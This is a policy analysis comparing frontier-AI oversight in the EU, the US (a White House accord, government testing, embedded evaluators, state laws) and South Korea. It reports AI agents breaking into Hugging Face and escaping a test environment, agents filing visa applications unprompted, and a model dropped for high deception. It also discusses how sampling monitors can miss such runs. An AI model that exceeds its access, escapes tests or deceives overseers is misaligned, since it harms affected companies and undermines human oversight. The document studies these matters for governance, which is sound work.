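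The Omnibus also adds to the Office's work. The same staff of about 145 people now has to oversee a large share of Europe's chatbots and AI features as well as the models behind them, and this work includes new rules on labelling AI-generated content. Some of the staff can presumably do both jobs, but a complaint about a chatbot used by millions of Europeans is likely to compete for their time with a test that went wrong across the Atlantic.

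## The White House accord of September 2026 and voluntary testing in the United States

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Article 55. Its government has relied on agreements with developers, some of which give officials access to models at a stage where the AI Office's powers are in doubt. The best-known agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, deals with audits. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page statement on 29 September 2026. It is named after the administration's new official term for AI.

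### What the companies promised

The accord has four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
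- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight, with reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The first promise responds to the summer's break-ins. Because it covers training, it also applies to unreleased models, which the AI Act may exempt.

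The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no government-appointed auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also sets no level of risk at which a company must stop.

The auditor's task is narrower than that of an external evaluator under the EU Code. The auditor checks whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", while the Code's evaluators test what the model can do. A monitor designed to check one in every hundred agent runs would be operating as intended if it did so reliably, even if one of the other 99 runs contained a break-in.

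Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. None of the four layers includes this commitment, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made separately.

Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had already promised internal and external testing at the White House in July 2023. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have also signed the Code's safety chapter, which calls for oversight of this kind. The accord therefore adds most to the commitments of Nvidia and Meta. Meta accepted an outside check under the accord after refusing to sign the Code, but the accord sets no qualifications for the auditor, and no regulator receives the report.

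The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies that follow a standard set by law have less reason to worry about such claims.

### Jay Clayton and the first deadlines

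On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do.

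After the force's first meeting, Clayton said it had agreed on "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The force commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study risks. It also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

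The accord acquired dates on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what the companies agreed:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
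| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these steps, such as whether a company has announced its process. They may learn little about how good the controls are, because the companies write the standards themselves and the White House has described no penalty for missing a date.

### Government tests before release

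The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated their earlier agreements. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Some tests can be run in classified settings, which is useful when the correct answers to questions about weapons are secret.

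By the time of that announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". The announcement does not promise a public report on each model or describe any power to delay a release.

The White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for government testing in late June, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* overlooked Meta when it concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part.

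CAISI's position is also insecure. No statute establishes it, and one director lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, Tom's Hardware reports. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon while it was giving CAISI early access to its models.

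#### The June order

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gives security agencies a role in testing. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
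2. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development reaches that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences before a wider release.

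The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier version would have given the government 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In May the administration was reportedly considering compulsory review.

The NSA's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its agreements. The EU's compute threshold is a cruder measure of danger, but any company can calculate whether its model exceeds it, while only people with access to the classified tests can say where the NSA's threshold is.

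The rest of the arrangement is also hard to assess. The administration had completed the voluntary framework by 3 August but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the administration still had not published the framework five weeks later.

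### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary outside testing is not enough. Evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its public release, but the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, which tests of the finished model cannot show. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but the argument fits what happened in July.

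Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. If a company claims to monitor every internal use of its agents, for instance, an embedded evaluator could search the company's records for agents running without a monitor. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

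Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. The two already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

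METR is a better match. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it has started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and holding early talks with Hugging Face.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR, for a first phase of embedded evaluation. OpenAI presented this as a way of fulfilling the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and finds OpenAI's claim about the accord plausible, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The accord requires much less than Altman's pledge, so these judgments can both be right.

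#### Who decides what the evaluators publish

The companies publicly promised evaluators editorial independence, but according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both were still seeking strict control over publications in negotiations on 5 October. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

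The companies are legitimately concerned that an evaluator with an employee's access could carry trade secrets to a competitor. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That could be difficult in a field with so few qualified people, and METR already works with both companies. But to judge a model's risk, readers may need the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained the model.

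### The American arrangements and EU external evaluation compared

| | Who tests | What access they get | Who sees the results | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that the company engages | Not specified | The board committee; no duty to publish | The company fixes the problem; no penalty if it does not |
| June order | The NSA and other agencies | Covered models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | The government, which may share its assessments with developers | The government can advise, but the order gives it no power to block release |
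| CAISI agreements | Government evaluators | Unreleased models, often with few or no safeguards | The government and the developer | Voluntary improvements |
| Embedded evaluators | Organisations that the company selects | At Anthropic, employee-like access for METR; OpenAI's first phase appears more limited | The company and, after any redactions, the public | The company decides what to do, possibly under public pressure |
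| EU Code and Act | Independent evaluators that the company selects, with two exceptions; the Commission can also test | Enough to test the model properly, which can include a version with few safeguards | The AI Office; the public may get only a summary | The company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can order restrictions or a recall, and fine breaches |

The public could learn more from embedded evaluators than from evaluations under the Code, because METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, whereas an external evaluator's report under the Code might reach only the AI Office. The EU rules are much stronger on the consequences of a bad result. American testers can only try to persuade the company to act, unless the government uses a power from another law.

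#### Access by agreement and access by law

CAISI has already examined unreleased models with their safeguards removed. The Commission also has the power to evaluate models, but in its publicly known inquiries up to early December 2026, the AI Office only asked questions and requested documents. There is no public evidence that the Commission has used this power to obtain a model before release.

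A developer could cite the exemption in Article 2(8) to resist a demand for early access. CAISI avoids that dispute because the developer has agreed to the test. The US government can also delay European testers, as ENISA found with Mythos.

American companies have reasons beyond goodwill to cooperate with Washington, because the government can restrict exports of a model or stop buying from its developer. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) therefore describes the June order as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". A bad test result could have serious consequences for a company, even though the testing agreement itself contains none.

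But a developer can decline to submit its next model to CAISI, end an evaluator's access after a pilot, or ignore the accord's deadlines without breaching any duty in the accord or the June order. A company can also leave the EU Code, but its duties under the Act would remain. It could avoid those duties for a future model only by keeping that model off the European market.

An American company that told customers or investors it had an independent audit when it had none could face a claim for deception. The claim would rest on the false statement, so the company could avoid it by openly dropping the audit.

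### The administration's case against binding rules

On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The administration and its supporters give several reasons for this preference.

Trump argues that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that leading would help the United States deal with AI's dangers. This argument is stronger against long approval procedures than against audits or incident reports, which need not delay a release much.

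David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and leads his council of science advisers, considers the accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. The accord's speed is an advantage. The companies signed within three months of the Hugging Face attack, while the Commission could not fine developers of frontier models until more than five years after it proposed the AI Act.

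Clayton also argues that existing law can deal with harm from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he pointed to consumer protection, product liability and the Justice Department. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they do not tell developers which tests to run beforehand. Criminal law fits the summer's incidents especially poorly, because the agents broke into other companies' systems without being told to.

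Clayton compares AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety together. But that example supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary ones because, as Sanger points out, Boeing cannot certify its own planes as fit to fly.

### Critics of voluntary promises

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House pledges, says the drafters already knew that promises alone would not be enough, and that this is why President Biden followed the pledges with an executive order. He told Sanger that AI's advances since then make it even clearer that the government must act again. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, but he is criticizing an approach he helped create.

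Sanger's own objection is that the companies' early-warning systems failed that summer. The companies had promised to test their models and limit the risks, but they discovered almost all the incidents only afterwards. A law might not have prevented the break-ins, since the EU's duties already applied to OpenAI and Anthropic in July, but it could at least have required the companies to report the break-ins to a regulator.

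Voluntary restraint has had some success. OpenAI dropped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model after it showed high levels of deception, a decision Sanger calls the cautious route. But under the accord, a competitor that found the same problem could still have released its model in the United States.

Some of the companies want more than voluntary commitments. All six signed the accord, which says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei went much further in November, calling for regulators to have the power to block a model's training or release. In late October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would include many of the accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring.

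Clayton has also moved towards one binding rule. In October he said the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting, after learning that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat." A reporting duty would resemble the one in Article 55, but Clayton justified it by the State Department incident and did not cite the EU's example.

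## Frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no equivalent of Article 55, but California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring the largest frontier-model developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report dangerous incidents to the state. These laws resemble the EU's rules closely enough to raise the question of whether the states copied them.

### How the states got their laws

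California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, proposed in 2024, was much stricter and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to work out a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 adopts key elements of the experts' report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

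New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". By then she had agreed amendments with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended act as aligned with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

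Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of it applies from January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The table compares the three state laws with the EU Act and its Code of Practice. The state columns are based on the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

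| | EU Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Same | Same |
| Risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and others the company identifies | Weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight | Same | Same |
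| Scale of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Publication | Full documents to the AI Office; public summaries only where necessary | Framework, and a report on each new model, with redactions | Same | Same, plus the audit report |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
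| Outside checks | External evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | Optional | Optional | Annual audit of the company's compliance |
| Whistleblowers | Existing EU directive | Specific protection for staff who work on risk | Nothing in the act | Specific protection for staff who work on risk |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

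Some secondary sources differ from the statutes. The most detailed comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by the Washington research centre CSIS, gives SB 53's start date as January 2027 instead of January 2026, and the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days instead of 72 hours.

### What the state laws cover

The states' compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times the EU's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is well above the EU threshold but would have needed more than twice the training compute to reach the states' threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tracked three models above the states' threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Anthropic made none of the three models, yet it has published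 a framework to meet California's requirements.

All three statutes count the computing power a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. This partly addresses Caputo's objection that compute thresholds miss the gains from newer methods, though the statutes still don't count the computing power a model uses to answer queries.

The European Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the EU threshold, but no state agency can. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt any changes.

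The revenue test makes a large difference to young companies. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In California it must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. It does not need a safety framework, and the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers. In the EU the same start-up would have to meet all four duties in Article 55 and could face a fine of up to 15 million euros.

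The states also define the risks more narrowly than the Code does. None of them includes manipulation, so a model that helped to deceive millions of voters would be outside their laws however much damage it did. Their cyber category covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the Code's category of cyber offence would cover the risk, but the states' category probably would not.

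Incident reporting shows the same pattern. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of the EU's, but it applies to fewer events. The Code requires a company to report the theft of its model weights within five days, whereas the three states count theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and there was no sign of billion-dollar damage, so it would probably have been reportable only under the law's provision on deception. That provision applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Escaping from a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone, so OpenAI could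 argue that it had nothing to report in California, even though the Code's five-day deadline plainly covers such a break-in.

The state laws are clearer than the EU AI Act about models that a company has not released. They define catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the chance that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's Office of Emergency Services has an explicit right to these summaries, though it must keep them confidential and the developer carries out the assessments itself. In the EU, it is open to argument whether Article 2(8) lets the AI Office ask about unreleased models at all.

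### How SB 53 makes a company's framework binding

SB 53 lets companies write their own rules, as the Seoul commitments do, whereas a prescriptive law sets the rules itself. Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments, but under SB 53 the state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and its response to incidents. If the developer fails to follow the framework, California's attorney general can sue.

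Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model above a certain biology threshold until outside experts have tested its safeguards. The company releases such a model in March, and the experts finish in May. If the promise were purely voluntary, the company would risk only bad publicity. To fine it under the AI Act, the Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55, perhaps by proving that the company had not adequately evaluated the model or reduced its risks. In California, the attorney general would need to prove only what the company had promised and when it released the model, regardless of whether the model was dangerous.

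The legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law therefore made the practice a legal obligation.

The method depends on what companies are willing to promise. The statute requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, but it sets no minimum standard of safety, so a company that uses vague language makes few commitments it could break. xAI's August 2025 policy, for example, said the company "may utilize" its thresholds, which would have given a prosecutor very little basis for alleging a violation.

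A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore change its internal rules up to a month before the public found out. The attorney general could argue that the old version still binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the statute does not settle the point.

SB 53 does not directly enforce promises that a company makes outside the framework it writes for regulators, such as those in Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy. But it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply if Anthropic claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew it was not, though Anthropic could still drop a promise openly.

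The duty to report on each model is firmer. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators, before or when it releases a model. For a model above the compute threshold, a delay like the three weeks Google went without publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to defend. The statute exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could try calling its release an experiment, but that argument would be weak for a model open to the general public.

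New York's version leaves slightly less room for vagueness, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charge developers for its costs. The office could, for example, require companies to send it their frameworks directly, without a new law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the office and the shorter deadline for reporting incidents as protections beyond California's.

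#### The Illinois audit

Illinois adds an independent audit of whether companies keep their commitments. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted versions of the published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

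The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group, like the one Anthropic runs with its embedded evaluator Accenture, would disqualify an auditor.

The Illinois auditor, like the one in the White House accord, checks the company and does not test its models, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But the audit, unlike external evaluation under the EU Code, has no exception for models similar to older ones, and the public can see at least part of the report.

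A draft of California's SB 53 also required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. CSIS reports that New York's bill lost its audit requirement too, after fierce opposition.

#### Whistleblowers

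California's whistleblower rules are more detailed than anything in the EU Code. They protect employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

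SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who notice a danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Still, SB 53 protects staff in San Francisco, whom the EU directive probably does not cover. Illinois has similar rules, but Wilson Sonsini notes that California also lets covered employees sue over retaliation themselves. New York's legislators removed their whistleblower provisions, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

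### The same company under both penalty systems

Take a frontier developer with a worldwide turnover of 10 billion euros. Its maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of that:

0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, roughly the company's revenue for one hour. If we treat a euro as equal to a dollar for simplicity, California would need to prove 300 separate violations to reach the European maximum. New York and Illinois would need about 100 each, because their limit rises to $3 million after the first violation. California's statute has no rule for counting violations, so a long breach might be one violation or many.

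Each state can penalize the same conduct, so once all three laws fully apply, a company that broke its framework for the first time could owe up to $3 million in total, or about 1% of the maximum EU fine. Unlike the European Commission, state regulators have no power under these laws to order a dangerous model off the market.

But the EU's larger fine may be harder to impose. The Commission must show that a company intentionally or negligently breached broad duties whose meaning companies dispute, while California can rely on the company's own statements. The publicity from losing such a case would hurt a large developer more than the penalty.

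### Did the states copy the EU?

One explanation for the similarities is the de jure Brussels effect, from Bradford's theory. CSIS rejects that explanation in favour of "coevolution", in which the EU, the states and the companies developed their rules at the same time and influenced one another.

Part of the argument for coevolution is that some of the same people worked on the European and American rules. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after its veto, chaired part of the work on the EU Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the expert report that informed SB 53. The same few companies lobbied on the different texts, and many of the same campaign groups took part in both debates. State legislators also coordinated with one another.

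CSIS also notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came before the EU had agreed its frontier rules. The order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who settled on a lower figure. It remains the reference point for most state bills, and California, New York and Illinois all kept it.

The dates are less conclusive than CSIS suggests. The European Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models in June 2023, four months before Biden's order. Shared experts do not rule out EU influence. Three drafts of the Code had appeared before the Californian experts finished their report in June 2025, and Bommasani could have carried ideas from the Code to the report. Coevolution is also hard to disprove, because almost any similarity between two texts with common contributors would fit it.

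CSIS somewhat overstates the similarity by listing publication of a safety framework among four measures common to all the texts. Under the EU Code, a company publishes only a summary, and only where necessary. SB 53 centres on publication, and on this point it is closer to the companies' existing practice than to the EU Code.

The findings in the California statute mention the state's expert group and the companies' voluntary frameworks, but not the EU. All three state laws also lack the most distinctive features of the EU rules, including the 10^25 threshold, manipulation as a risk and external evaluation before release. If the states had been copying the EU, at least one of these features would probably appear in their laws.

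#### A Sacramento effect

The evidence that states copied one another is much stronger. This might be called a Sacramento effect, a version of the Brussels effect in which states follow California rather than the EU.

New York's amending act repealed the original RAISE provisions and replaced them with text that often matches California's SB 53 word for word. It also carries over SB 53's introductory findings, including a reference to AI's potential to help with "wildfire forecasting", which is a more pressing concern in California than in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports identical.

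Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled "in significant part" on the California and New York laws. Its whistleblower rules follow California's, while its penalties and 72-hour deadline follow New York's. According to Wilson Sonsini, Connecticut has also used California's compute and revenue thresholds in a law that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers.

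The three states' laws may also affect what developers do in the rest of the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have created a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers offer the same models nationwide. This applies Bradford's reasoning about the cost of splitting a product to the United States. The argument fits published documents best, since a framework on a company's website is available in every state.

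#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Distinctive wording is the best evidence available now that a state law drew on the EU rules, because two legislatures are unlikely to write the same unusual phrase by chance. A shared requirement to report incidents is weaker evidence, since legislatures can decide on that independently. A state law with the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, or its list of incident deadlines, would suggest EU influence.

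Similar ideas are much weaker evidence of borrowing. For example, SB 53 mentions "multiple-tiered thresholds", and the Code requires companies to define risk tiers. California could have taken this idea from the Code, but OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are older than both, and the Code's drafters had studied company policies.

Drafting records could help settle such cases. The evidence for EU influence would be strong if a provision first appeared in a bill after the EU published something similar, and the committee's analysis or a legislator's emails cited the European text. The Code cannot be the source of any provision that was already in SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed that bill before the first draft of the Code came out. Those provisions include requirements to report incidents within 72 hours and to use outside auditors. The AI Act itself could still have influenced SB 1047,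 since the Act's final text predates the veto.

SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate "international standards" into their frameworks, so European standards could enter American practice without any change in the law. When California reviews its own definitions, however, the statute favors federal definitions over international standards. It directs officials to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes, but only to consider thresholds in international standards.

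### Federal preemption

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides the state laws, a power known as preemption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, according to a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025).

Trump revived the effort that November, calling for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In December he signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

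The most detailed proposal came on 4 June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would block state regulation of AI development for three years. California's new law would be among the state laws affected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

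The draft would replace the state laws with similar national rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's rules for frontier models "closely track" those of California, New York and Illinois. The draft could therefore make California's approach national law while suspending California's own statute.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because of its sweeping preemption of state laws. A national law would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but it would also stop states from trying stricter measures, such as Illinois's audits. CSIS thinks federal legislators should learn from these state experiments, which have shown that modest laws close to industry practice can pass where stricter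 ones fail.

The states have prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute requires independent audits at least as strict as those in the Illinois act.

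As of July 2026, the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm thought Illinois's law was more open to a challenge because it requires audits. That requirement became harder for the administration to attack in September, when Trump signed an accord in which six companies promised to use external auditors.

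## South Korea's AI law and the search for common international standards

The US states adopted the federal government's compute threshold and left out the most distinctive parts of the EU's rules. The EU is more likely to have influenced South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024. The EU had approved its law seven months earlier, so Korean legislators could consult the finished text. The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026.

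### The AI Basic Act

Much of the Korean act promotes the country's AI industry by supporting research, data centres and training. The rest regulates the industry, and Article 32 covers the most powerful systems. A company whose system passes a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. The company must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how it has carried out these duties.

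The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. The system must also use the most advanced technology, and its risks must have broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all the criteria. Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP a few months later, so either the extra conditions excluded them or the ministry estimated their training compute differently.

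The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. If a company skips the risk assessment in Article 32, the ministry must first order it to correct the failure, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines, and said it would investigate during that time only in serious cases, such as a death.

For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum EU fine is 300 million euros, roughly 17,000 times the maximum Korean fine. No large developer would change a model just to avoid the Korean fine, but it might still comply to stay on good terms with the government or to avoid a ministry order to suspend a service.

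The Korean drafters adopted some of the EU's rules and left out others:

| EU rule | In the Korean act? |
|---|---|
| Stricter duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending and medical devices | Yes, for "high-impact" AI |
| Application to foreign companies, with a local representative | Yes, but only larger companies need a representative |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes |
| Extra duties above a compute threshold | Yes, with a higher threshold |
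| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | No |
| A copyright policy and a summary of training data | No |
| External evaluation before release, as in the Code | No |
| Fines based on turnover | No |

The rules on high-impact AI are the best evidence of EU influence, because their list of sensitive uses overlaps heavily with the EU's. The requirement to appoint a local representative is weaker evidence, because Korean privacy rules have required large foreign companies to appoint one since 2019. However, that earlier requirement resembles a provision of the GDPR.

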